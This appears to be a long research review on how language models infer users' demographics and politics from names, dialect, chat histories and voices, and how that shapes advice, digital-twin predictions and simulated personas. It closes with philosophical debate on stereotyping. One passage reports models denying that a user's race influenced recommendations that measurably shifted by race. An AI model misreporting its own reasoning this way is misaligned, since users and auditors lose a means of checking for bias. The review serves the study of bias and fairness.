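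Larger models seem more reluctant to guess from a single cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave models a cue and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from late 2025, correctly classified 99.3% of users when a note stated their race. It answered "Black" for only 9.7% of users who wrote in African American English and for 8.6% to 35.6% of those with typically Black first names, depending on the list of names. With no cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B nearly always answered "White".

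A long record of ordinary use reveals much more about a user than a name does. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message in which users stated their own demographics, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, to guess those demographics from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine how often a guessed group is correct with how many of that group's members are found, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. A conventional classifier scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model added little on age.

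The model correctly guessed the typical user's country and gender from the first 5% of their messages, and its guesses didn't change as it read more. That figure excludes users the model never got right, and 5% was the smallest share the researchers tested. The full collection had 1.2 million messages, and 5% of an average user's history was dozens of them, so the model had more than a first impression to work from.

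The model misjudged some groups more often than others. It recognized 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it classed 165 of the 360 women as men. Even perfect reasoning would produce some imbalance, because two thirds of the users were men and the prompt allowed only "male" or "female", so a reasoner with little evidence would mostly answer "male". The model's explanations suggest that it also relied on stereotypes. In a sample of 600, Zaman and Garimella found it associating questions about Linux or finance with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. When it placed users outside the four countries, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times out of 124. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, and it took some of them to be younger because they discussed 3D modelling software.

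### From guess to answer

A wrong guess about the user does them no harm in the conversation if the answer stays the same. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 study of whether first names affect ChatGPT's answers, distinguishes fairness towards the person asking from fairness towards the people an answer is about, such as job applicants. It argues that the first deserves more attention, since people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. With hundreds of millions of users, slight differences in answers between names could reinforce stereotypes even if no single user noticed one.

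*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) measured how models' recommendations changed with cues about the user's race. The researchers generated about 120,000 requests for advice on American universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and sent them to seven models from 2024. Some requests stated the user's race and asked the model to keep it in mind. Others only hinted at it, through features of dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. For each recommended place, the researchers looked up what share of the residents or students were of the user's race.

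Stating the user's race changed the recommendations a great deal, unless the user was White. Mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had hardly any. The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that the models recommended to Black users, grouped by the model's reply.

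| Model | No sign of race in the request | Reply: race had no influence | Reply: race had an influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 15 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9 | 11 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 17 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 12 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9 | 12 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 18 | 47 |

Even when a model denied any influence, its recommendations leaned towards Black neighbourhoods by 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points. When the request only hinted at race, the models acknowledged an influence at most 7.7% of the time. Models are often unreliable at explaining their own outputs, so these denials may not be deliberate concealment. But a user who suspects that her dialect or hobbies affected an answer can't find out by asking.

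It is harder to say whether the shifts were too large, because the study measured who lives in the recommended places, not whether users would have liked them, and some Black students do want a historically Black college. Other changes are hard to defend. When requests described the same worry about cost and differed only in dialect, answers to Black users emphasized part-time work more, and answers to Hispanic users emphasized lenient admissions more. Stating a race could also narrow the answer too far. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black housed only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

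When there were no signs of the user's race, the recommendations were close to those for White users, so people from other groups had to reveal more about themselves to get an answer that fitted them equally well.

Models can also infer a user's group from their opinions. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, four statements typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They entered the statements as custom instructions or talked about them until ChatGPT stored them in memory, and never named a party. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects. When they asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border barriers and term limits for Congress to the account with Republican instructions, and clean energy and automatic voter registration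 to the one with Democratic instructions. When they asked how to improve the world, it again suggested securing borders to the Republican account, along with church programmes. The answers about science news hardly differed.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared wording using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The answers to the Democratic accounts scored 0.31 and 0.32 against those to an account with no stated views, while the answers to the Republican accounts scored 0.25 and 0.26. The researchers take this as a sign that ChatGPT's default leans left. However, the two Republican accounts scored only 0.23 against each other, lower than either scored against the neutral account. With only one answer to most questions, word overlap can't separate the effect of politics from chance. The border proposals are better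 evidence, because none of the four statements mentioned immigration. ChatGPT appears to have inferred a type of voter from a few opinions, and then inferred other opinions that the user had never expressed.

Cues about the user may affect newer models' answers to some kinds of question more than others. In informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, one invented user talked about Aspen and boarding school, and another about double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini later estimated the first user's income at 800,000 dollars or more and the second's at about 85,000, but its salary advice differed by only 2%, at roughly 147,500 and 145,000 dollars. Claude showed the same pattern. Suggestions for books and holidays did change with the cues. Book requests that were chatty and included an emoji tended to bring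 romance, while blunt ones brought science fiction and thrillers. Travel suggestions stressed safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and included more surfing and nightlife for users who seemed masculine.

These tests used few prompts, and a cheerful tone may be evidence of a taste for cheerful books whatever the writer's gender. The claim about serious advice has better support. In Tonneau and colleagues' much larger experiment, GPT-5.2's advice on health and legal questions did not measurably differ between users it took to be Black and users it took to be White, but it recommended salaries about 1,200 dollars higher to users it took to be Black. One explanation is that developers have trained their models not to act on such guesses where doing so would look like discrimination, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

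### The same group, signalled differently

Most of these experiments use one kind of cue to stand for the group. A model that responds to the user's race itself should respond in much the same way to a typically Black name, African American English and a note saying that the user is Black. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. The researchers picked questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender.

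For every question, they calculated how far each cue moved the model's answer from its answer without a cue. They then checked whether different cues moved the same answers in the same direction. A correlation of 1 would mean two cues' patterns of change matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
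| Chat histories from different collections, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Chat history and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The last two rows pose the biggest problem for earlier research. How the researchers signalled the user's race mattered more than which race they signalled. This is probably partly because a note with any name in it changes the prompt in much the same way, while a long chat history changes it in another. But the choice of cue also affected which group fared better. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users fared better. An auditor using a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues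 supported in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

Cues carry information besides group membership. Dialect changes the grammar of the question, and a chat history makes the prompt longer and more complex. The prompt's reading level predicted the answer in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 7B never classed a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. Dialect seems to have changed its answers without any guess about race, so looking inside a model for a demographic guess could miss the problem.

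*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96. These results differ from those of Tonneau and colleagues mostly because the two papers correlated different things. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the answers themselves, and a question about a software engineer's pay will get a high figure under any cue. Tonneau and colleagues compared only the changes that the cue produced, which is a stricter test. Even by the looser measure, correlations fell to between 0.73 and 0.90 when models judged whether medical claims were true.

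Weeber and colleagues collected 10.5 million responses from seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o mini. They signalled age, gender or race in six ways and tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of trait and task. A name in the system prompt (the instructions a model reads before the conversation) produced significant differences in only one of the 24 combinations. When the user stated the trait outright, 20 combinations showed differences. For instance, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

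A likely reason is that a model treats a stated trait as a request to take it into account, as it might when the investor volunteers her age. Experiments that state the user's race or gender before an unrelated question may therefore overstate how much models personalize when no one has mentioned these traits.

### Hearing a cue and using it

A voice carries cues to age and gender that the speaker can't easily leave out. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) used synthetic voices to test eight models that accept speech. They measured stereotyping by having each model choose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of what the speaker had said. They measured personalization by telling the model to adapt to the speaker, for example by picking the men's or the women's version of a razor.

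For gender, the models that stereotyped less also tended to personalize less when the prompt asked them to. The pattern for age was similar but weaker. Some models looked fair because they had failed to recognize who was speaking. Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, recognized only 13% of elderly speakers as elderly and chose the stereotype for them 49% of the time, nearly an even split. When a line of text stated the speaker's age, it chose the stereotype 76% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni recognized most elderly speakers but was also close to balanced, choosing the stereotype 53% of the time, and stating their age in the text raised that to 85%. Across the eight models, stating the age raised stereotypical choices by 20 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9 for young ones.

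So a low stereotyping score can mean that a model didn't detect the cue, that it detected the cue but didn't act on it, or that it would act on the trait only if it was stated in writing. Only the second is desirable in an assistant. But the link between stereotyping and personalization doesn't show that developers must accept stereotyping to get personalization. It is based on eight models, and a model that mostly ignores voices will score low on both measures. The eight models didn't reliably distinguish when the speaker's age or gender was relevant.

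### Test prompts and real conversations

Only Zaman and Garimella studied records of people using a chatbot for their own purposes, and they measured guesses about those people rather than changes in the answers. Their volunteers came from a crowdworking site and were younger and more technical than their countries' populations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used the real ChatGPT, but with invented users. Neplenbroek and colleagues, Kantharuban and colleagues, and Ambilduke and colleagues used artificial prompts or voices throughout. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also used artificial conversations, five-turn dialogues written by GPT-4o with exactly one demographic cue in each of the user's turns. These designs let researchers change one thing at a time, but they pack more stereotypes into a conversation than real users usually do.

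The two comparisons of cues are closer to ordinary use in one respect, because both placed conversations that real people had held with chatbots for research datasets before the test questions. From these histories, the models in Tonneau and colleagues' experiment classed fewer than 2% of Black users as Black. Weeber and colleagues nevertheless found significant differences between groups in 9 of their 24 combinations, and another cue reproduced the same differences in only two of those nine. An experiment with names or stated traits is therefore a poor guide to how models will respond to cues in a real conversation.

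The subject of the earlier conversation may account for some of these differences. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) sorted the same kind of histories by topic, because people from different groups tend to raise different things with a chatbot. According to Tonneau and colleagues, it found that topic is an important predictor of the advice that follows. In one of their examples, a Black man asks about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power before he asks whether to see a doctor about losing weight. If the talk of cars changes the medical advice, removing every sign of his race from the conversation won't remove that effect.

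## What happens as the description of the user grows?

When a model knows only a user's name or hobby, it has little more to go on than what is typical of people in the same group. A long description should make the model rely less on the group, because most of the description is evidence about the individual. Researchers have tested this mainly with *digital twins*, language models that read a long description of a real person and then answer questions as that person would. Researchers can then compare the model's answers with the person's own.

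Predicting a person's answers differs from advising that person, though. A twin of the retired engineer should pick the fund she would pick, even if it charges very high fees, whereas an assistant should warn her about the fees. Results on twins show how well a model can infer what someone is like from a long text, but they are only indirect evidence of what it would then recommend.

### Five hundred answers per person

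Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built digital twins of people from a panel of more than 2,000 Americans, who had each spent almost two and a half hours answering over 500 questions. Fourteen questions were about demographics, such as age, income, religion and party. The rest covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and whether the person would buy particular products at particular prices, and included repeats of well-known experiments on human biases. One person's answers came to about 128,000 characters of text.

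In spring 2025, panel members took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing news to hiring by algorithm. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each participant's earlier answers and had it fill in the new surveys as that person's simulated twin. They compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, using two main measures.

*Accuracy* is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 5, the accuracy is 0.83. *Correlation* is calculated across participants, separately for each outcome. It is high when the people who gave high answers have twins who did too, and an error shared by all the twins does not affect it.

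| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation in the top row isn't zero, probably because participants got different versions of some surveys and each twin got the same version as its human.

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because uniformly random answers reach 0.629. When panel members answered an earlier set of questions twice, they matched their own answers with an accuracy of only 0.817. Most of the achievable range therefore lies between 0.629 and 0.817, and GPT-4.1 covered more than half of it without any information about the person.

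This affects how to interpret more favourable results. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and colleagues, who built agents from interviews with over 1,000 people. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, those agents were 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. The same kind of ratio would be 92% for GPT-4.1's twins, 90% with no information about the person, and 77% for random answers. The two projects used different questions, so the percentages don't show which method is better. An interview may well reveal things that a questionnaire misses, since people can bring up what matters to them. But a high ratio is weak evidence of that unless one also knows how accurate the model is without the interview.

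Park and colleagues also reported higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, which is an easier test. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that friends matter than that bribery is fine, so a model can score well by predicting the average answer to each question.

### Why did accuracy barely rise?

Going from 14 facts to more than 500 raised the correlation by a third but barely improved accuracy. The arithmetic of calibrated predictions suggests that this is because both correlations are low, not because GPT-4.1 ignored most of what it was given. If predictions are calibrated and have a correlation *r* with the truth, their typical error is √(1 − r²) times the spread of people's answers. When *r* rises from 0.145 to 0.197, this error falls by about 1%. The twins given only demographics had an average error of 0.254, and 1% of that is roughly 0.002, which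 is the difference in the table.

Accuracy figures can also understate improvement. One outcome measured how much participants felt a lack of control. Its correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full description, while accuracy rose from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues describe the accuracy as virtually unchanged, but the average error fell from 0.108 to 0.093, or by about 14%.

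The low correlations may be due more to the questions than to the model. To find out how much predictive information the descriptions contained, the researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. Unlike GPT-4.1, it learned from other participants' answers to the same question. Even with 650 participants, its average correlation stayed below 0.29, and below 0.18 when it used only demographics. It needed answers from about 180 participants to match GPT-4.1, which had none.

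So 500 answers can describe a person in detail and still contain very little information about a particular question. In the shrinkage formula, *n* counts only signals of the thing being estimated. Someone's extraversion score and choice of detergent are at best faint signals of whether they would share a news story, and adding hundreds of faint signals that overlap doesn't produce a strong one. Similarly, when the investor asks about the 10,000 dollars, a year of her chats about recipes and travel would help an assistant less than her one sentence about the pension.

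The length of the text itself mattered little. A summary a tenth as long, with test scores and percentiles instead of individual answers, did about as well as the full record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, did not significantly outperform GPT-4.1, and neither did a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the panel's data.

### Did the twins stay too close to their groups?

The study later appeared in the journal *Science Advances*, with a harsher verdict. The researchers call the twins "funhouse mirrors", a phrase repeated in the title of the AAAS press release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. They list five distortions, the first of which is "insufficient individuation", meaning that the twins' answers resemble one another too much. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The answers based on the full description were also closer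 to those based on demographics alone (an average distance of 0.132 of the scale) than to the real person's (0.252).

Neither finding shows that the twins moved too little, because both would also be true of an ideal reasoner. As the spread ratio implies, calibrated predictions with a correlation of 0.2 vary only a fifth as much as people do. The twins would vary too little only if they fell below that level, which can't be seen by comparing them with the full human spread. That comparison does show that they varied too much on the ten outcomes where they varied at least as much as people, unless their predictions were perfect.

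The distances of 0.132 and 0.252 can be tested in a similar way. When a calibrated reasoner gets more information, the average squared change in its predictions equals the fall in its average squared error. Write σ for the standard deviation of people's answers. For the twins' correlations,

fall in squared error = (0.197² − 0.145²) × σ² ≈ 0.018σ²

The typical change should then be the square root of this, about 0.13σ. On a scale with two ends, σ can't exceed half the scale's length, so the typical change should be at most 0.067 of the scale. The actual change averaged 0.132 of the scale, at least twice as much. An ideal reasoner's new predictions would also have been about seven times closer to its old predictions than to the person's answers, but the twins' new predictions were less than twice as close.

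Peng and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it depends on averages that hide differences between outcomes. Larger changes were justified where the correlation rose a lot, as it did for lack of control. Some of the movement may also be random. GPT-4.1 had to choose whole points on each scale, and its settings allowed some chance in that choice, so two sets of answers could differ even without new information. Removing most of the randomness improved the correlation. Still, these figures don't support the idea that GPT-4.1 kept to the demographic answer. Its answers seem to have changed a good deal, often without moving closer to the person's own.

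One of the 19 studies, on whether governments should regulate fees and surcharges, provides better evidence of stereotyping. Conservative participants favoured regulation less than liberal ones, and the twins reproduced this difference but exaggerated how strongly liberals supported regulation. GPT-4.1 overweighted participants' politics even though it was given each person's 500 answers. The comparison with real liberals makes this evidence convincing because it shows that the twins misrepresented the group, not just that they resembled it.

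Peng and colleagues also suggest that the twins' answers shrink towards GPT-4.1's own tendencies. Proper shrinkage would pull them towards the true average of the population. The twins' averages differed from people's by about a third of a standard deviation, so the whole panel of twins estimated Americans' average views about as accurately as a sample of ten real people would. The twins trusted others more than the people they were modelled on did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and knew far more about fees.

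Some of these errors would be harmless in an adviser, who is supposed to know about fees, but they do harm if the adviser assumes the user knows the same things. An assistant that pictures the investor as well-informed and trusting, much like its own default, may skip the explanation of expense ratios that she needs or forget to ask whether she is comfortable buying funds online. More information about her doesn't automatically correct this. The twins had plenty of information, which made their answers more varied but did not make their averages more accurate.

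Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Gaps in the model's training text could explain this, as the researchers suggest. For moderates, a simpler explanation is that shrinkage produces smaller errors for typical people even if the model represents everyone equally well.

### A profile and a conversation

An assistant learns about its user more often through conversation than through a questionnaire. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, compared the two using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family, competition and confidence in elections. Using 1,000 respondents and 55 questions from the survey, they had seven models answer under three conditions. In the first, the model had no information about the person. In the second, it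 received a short profile with facts such as age, education, occupation and continent. In the third, it received a conversation in which the person asked a chatbot for career or investment advice.

Zhong and colleagues measured agreement as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's across the 55 questions, the easier kind described above. They also measured how often the model's answers were closer than the person's to the centre of the person's group. The centre is the median answer to each question among people of, for example, the same age group or level of education. Another random member of the group would be closer to the centre than the person about half the time. Zhong and colleagues treat this 50% as the human baseline and anything well above it as stereotyping.

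| Model | Agreement, no information | Agreement, profile | Agreement, career conversation | Closer to centre, profile | Closer to centre, conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
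| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

The last column averages over both kinds of conversation. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, is the newest of the seven models. Its answers were closer to the centre for 80.8% of users when it was given a profile, but for only 32.4% when it was given a conversation. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles make models replace the individual with a group prototype, and that conversation partly reverses this.

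The weak point in this argument is the baseline. A random member of the group is a good model of how people vary but a poor prediction of any one of them. The assistant that knows only that a user belongs to group A, whose mean risk tolerance is 4, would do best to estimate 4. That estimate is closer to the centre than practically every member of the group, so the assistant would score nearly 100% on this measure without making a mistake. It would score about 65% after one statement from each user and about 58% after four. The score falls towards 50% as the assistant learns more, but an ideal reasoner's score never drops below 50%.

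By that standard, 80.8% is not too high for a model that has seen only a handful of demographic facts. The larger Llama and Qwen models were both closer to the centre and in better agreement with people. Zhong and colleagues call this a paradox, but it is also what one would expect, because better predictions lie closer to the group when group membership is the only information available.

The 32.4% rate is suspicious because it suggests that GPT-5.1's answers after a conversation were more extreme than those of most real people. Agreement with the user also fell, from 0.584 when GPT-5.1 knew nothing about them to 0.574 after a conversation about investments and 0.539 after one about careers, so the model had moved away from the group without getting closer to the person. But another of the study's measures complicates this, because on average across users, the model's answers after a conversation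 were still closer to the centre than people's own. That is hard to reconcile with a rate of 32.4% unless a minority of users had very extreme answers.

A better sign of stereotyping is whether a model exaggerates the differences between groups. Zhong and colleagues measured this by dividing the distance between groups in the model's answers by the distance in people's answers. With profiles, the ratio was 1.46 for Qwen2.5 72B and 1.77 for QwQ-32B, so these models, from 2024 and 2025, did stereotype. For GPT-5.1 it was 0.95, which is close to what an accurate reasoner would produce. GPT-5.1 was thus among the models that exaggerated group differences least, even though it had one of the highest rates of closeness to the group centre.

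Conversation failed to help because the real respondents never took part. GPT-5 wrote the users' side of every conversation from the same demographic profile. In the published example, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest, and whether he should study Excel, bookkeeping or project administration. The model must then say how much confidence he has in elections. The questions about Excel contain almost no evidence on that point, and GPT-5 wrote them, not the respondent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, still changed its answer from little confidence to a great deal. After the investment conversation, it chose "a great deal" while explaining that he had none.

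An ideal reasoner would ignore irrelevant remarks and keep using the demographic facts scattered among them. But six of the seven models agreed less with the user after a career conversation than after seeing the profile alone. People make a similar error, which psychologists call the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant details about someone weaken the influence of the relevant ones. Hearing trivia about a stranger may make a person rely less on a stereotype, which can look like open-mindedness, but it doesn't make their judgment better informed. Zhong and colleagues take their notion of stereotyping from the psychologists Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg, who in 1990 described impressions of people as lying on a continuum from those based on a category to those based on the individual. In these conversations, GPT-5.1 seems to have relied less on the user's category without responding more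 to the user as an individual.

Its manner of leaving was odd too. The researchers cut 200 of the career conversations short to see when the change set in.

| Model | Profile only | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 72.9% |

The percentages again show how often the model was closer to the group's centre than the user was. For GPT-5.1, the figure stayed the same for three turns, then dropped by 57 points as the user's side of the conversation grew from 94 words to 172, with hardly any new demographic facts. Evidence that accumulates turn by turn should shift an estimate gradually, and most of all at the start. The sudden drop suggests that once the conversation was long enough, the model began to treat the task differently, perhaps by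 playing a character. The wording of the instructions can't explain the drop, since the model got the same instructions whether it saw one turn or five.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with 80 conversations from PRISM, a collection of exchanges between chatbots and real people from many countries. Three of the four models, including GPT-5.1, again gave answers further from the group's centre than they did with a profile. Some of this movement may have been justified, because real users reveal something about themselves. But the test measured only the distance from the group, not whether the new answers were closer to what these users believed.

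In a further experiment, GPT-5.1 saw evidence about the individual alongside the profile. This consisted of short statements drawn from the person's own survey answers, for instance that this user strongly values family. Its answers then moved closer to the group, with the rate rising from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suspect that the model took the statements as further clues to the person's group. Alternatively, the statements may have made its answers less erratic and more accurate, which would also bring them closer to the centre. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether agreement with the person rose or fell.

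### Details that a model invents

The users' remarks in most of these conversations were invented, and a model can invent much more about a person. Companies and researchers who want to simulate public opinion often have only census data, so they ask a language model to fill in the rest of each person's life. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the results by generating about a million personas with six open models and varying how much of each persona the model made up.

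The simplest personas contained only facts such as age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data on how these occur together. At the next level, a model added items such as income, education and occupation from fixed lists. Then it added political affiliation, leisure interests and other subjective traits in its own words. At the last level, it wrote a free-form description of the person. For each kind of persona, the researchers simulated 1,000 people per American state and had a model choose how each would vote.

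The simulated 2024 presidential election came closest to the real result when the personas had the least detail. Each addition of invented detail moved the result further towards the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, both wrote the free-form descriptions and cast the votes, the Democratic candidate won every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had presumably been trained on text about those results. Columbia University's DAPLab, which lists the paper among its publications, calls this a "blue-shift". Personas with more invented detail were also more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheaper one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

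Coherent probabilities could not drift like this. By the law of total probability, the chance a model gives for a person described by a few basic facts must equal the average of the chances it would give for each life that person might have, weighted by how likely each life is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 60-year-old men in Wyoming a 25% chance of voting Democratic. It then writes life stories for a thousand of them. Nine in ten are warm, community-minded people, to whom it gives a 60% chance, and it gives the rest 10%. The average is now 55%, although the model wrote the stories itself and has no new information about Wyoming. Either the original 25% was wrong, or the model writes too many stories of one kind, or it gives too much weight to their details.

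Li and colleagues found signs that the stories themselves are skewed. The tone grew more positive and subjective as the model wrote more. The free descriptions were full of words like "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and contained little about hardship. One chat model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right instead, so the direction of the skew depends on the model.

The method of counting votes probably made the drift look larger than it was. The models had to pick one candidate for each persona, but the law applies to probabilities. If a model gives every persona in a state a 55% chance of voting Democratic and always picks the likelier option, its picks will show the whole state voting Democratic. So the picks could drift somewhat even if the model's probabilities were coherent. But that wouldn't explain why the invented lives were so cheerful, or why tastes in cars and films also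 shifted.

If the investor says that she sings in a choir, the assistant learns something it couldn't have worked out from her age, and it may reasonably change its estimates. If it only imagines that she sings in a choir, because many women of 68 do, it has restated its group prior, and changing its estimates would be an error, however plausible the guess. Adding such guesses makes the picture of her more vivid but, if anything, less likely to be true, since every guess would have to be right.

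An assistant that stores its own guesses can run into the same trouble with a real user. In the earlier example, a member of group A makes a single statement of 8, and the right estimate is 6. Suppose the assistant had already guessed from her group that she was a 4 and saved this to memory as "fairly cautious". If it later mistakes the note for something she said, it averages a 4 and an 8 with the group mean of 4, and its estimate falls to 5.3 because it has counted the group twice. With three such notes from different chats, all based on the same guess, the estimate would be 4.8. The assistant would have more notes about her but a less accurate estimate, which she could correct only if she knew the notes existed.

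## When is it wrong to judge a person by group statistics?

An ideal reasoner who relies on group averages keeps overall error low but misjudges people who are unlike their groups. Philosophers have asked whether those people have a fair complaint, mainly in cases involving strangers, employers and police. It is hardest to say what went wrong when the statistics are sound, because the misjudgment can't be blamed on a false belief about the group.

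### The Cosmos Club

The most discussed example happened to the historian John Hope Franklin in 1995, on the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. He was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, and as he walked through the club, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. He suggested that she try one of the attendants, who were all in uniform. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black.

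The philosopher Tamar Gendler, who brought the case into the debate in 2011, observed that the woman's assumption matched the club's statistics. Gendler concluded that people in a society structured by race must either ignore such statistics and know less, or absorb them and then struggle against the resulting biases. Basu reports in *The Specter of Normative Conflict* that this conclusion worries Jennifer Saul, because if fairness requires irrational beliefs, opponents of racism seem to have admitted to being irrational.

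Perhaps the woman's evidence was weaker than Gendler allowed. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, points out that she ignored Franklin's clothes, and that at eighty he would have been extremely old for an attendant. Bayes' rule shows how much the clothes alone could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the Black men in the club are attendants, that one attendant in a hundred is out of uniform, and that no member wears a uniform. The probability that a Black man out of uniform is an attendant is then only 16%. If so, the woman was stereotyping Franklin by the definition used here, because she gave his race more weight than her other evidence allowed.

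But this doesn't solve the general puzzle. Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, notes that adding Black attendants to the story can make the assumption as probable as we like. If attendants made up 999 of every 1,000 Black men in the club, a Black man in a suit would have a 91% chance of being an attendant, but Franklin would have been almost as insulted.

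### Treating people as individuals

Many people would say the woman failed to treat Franklin as an individual. The philosopher Lawrence Blum considers this failure a fault in all stereotyping. But what does it mean to fail to treat someone as an individual?

Treating a person as an individual can't mean never judging them by a group. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue that all judgment generalizes. An employer who reads an applicant's references, for example, relies on what is usually true of people with good references. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore defines treating a person as an individual as taking into account all the relevant information, statistical or otherwise, that one could reasonably get. By this standard, the woman's mistake was to overlook the suit, and she could have used the club's statistics along with it.

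Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, tests whether any of several such readings explains when stereotyping is wrong. Beeghly uses "stereotyping" more broadly than this report does, to mean any judgment of a person by group membership. In one test case, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket looks for someone in uniform and expects that person to help. This is stereotyping in Beeghly's sense, but nobody would blame the child for it.

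Lippert-Rasmussen's definition passes that test, but Beeghly thinks it doesn't capture what is wrong with failing to treat people as individuals. In 1965, gay customers and their supporters protested outside a Philadelphia lunch counter that refused to serve anyone who looked queer. Beeghly imagines a man who rides past on a bus and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect and can't get off the bus to talk to them, so he may well have used all the information he could reasonably get. If so, he has treated them as individuals under the definition, though he has surely done something wrong. The definition also applies to objects. Someone who misjudges a cup in her cupboard, when she could have looked, has failed to treat the cup as an individual, so the definition doesn't explain why the failure matters when it concerns a person.

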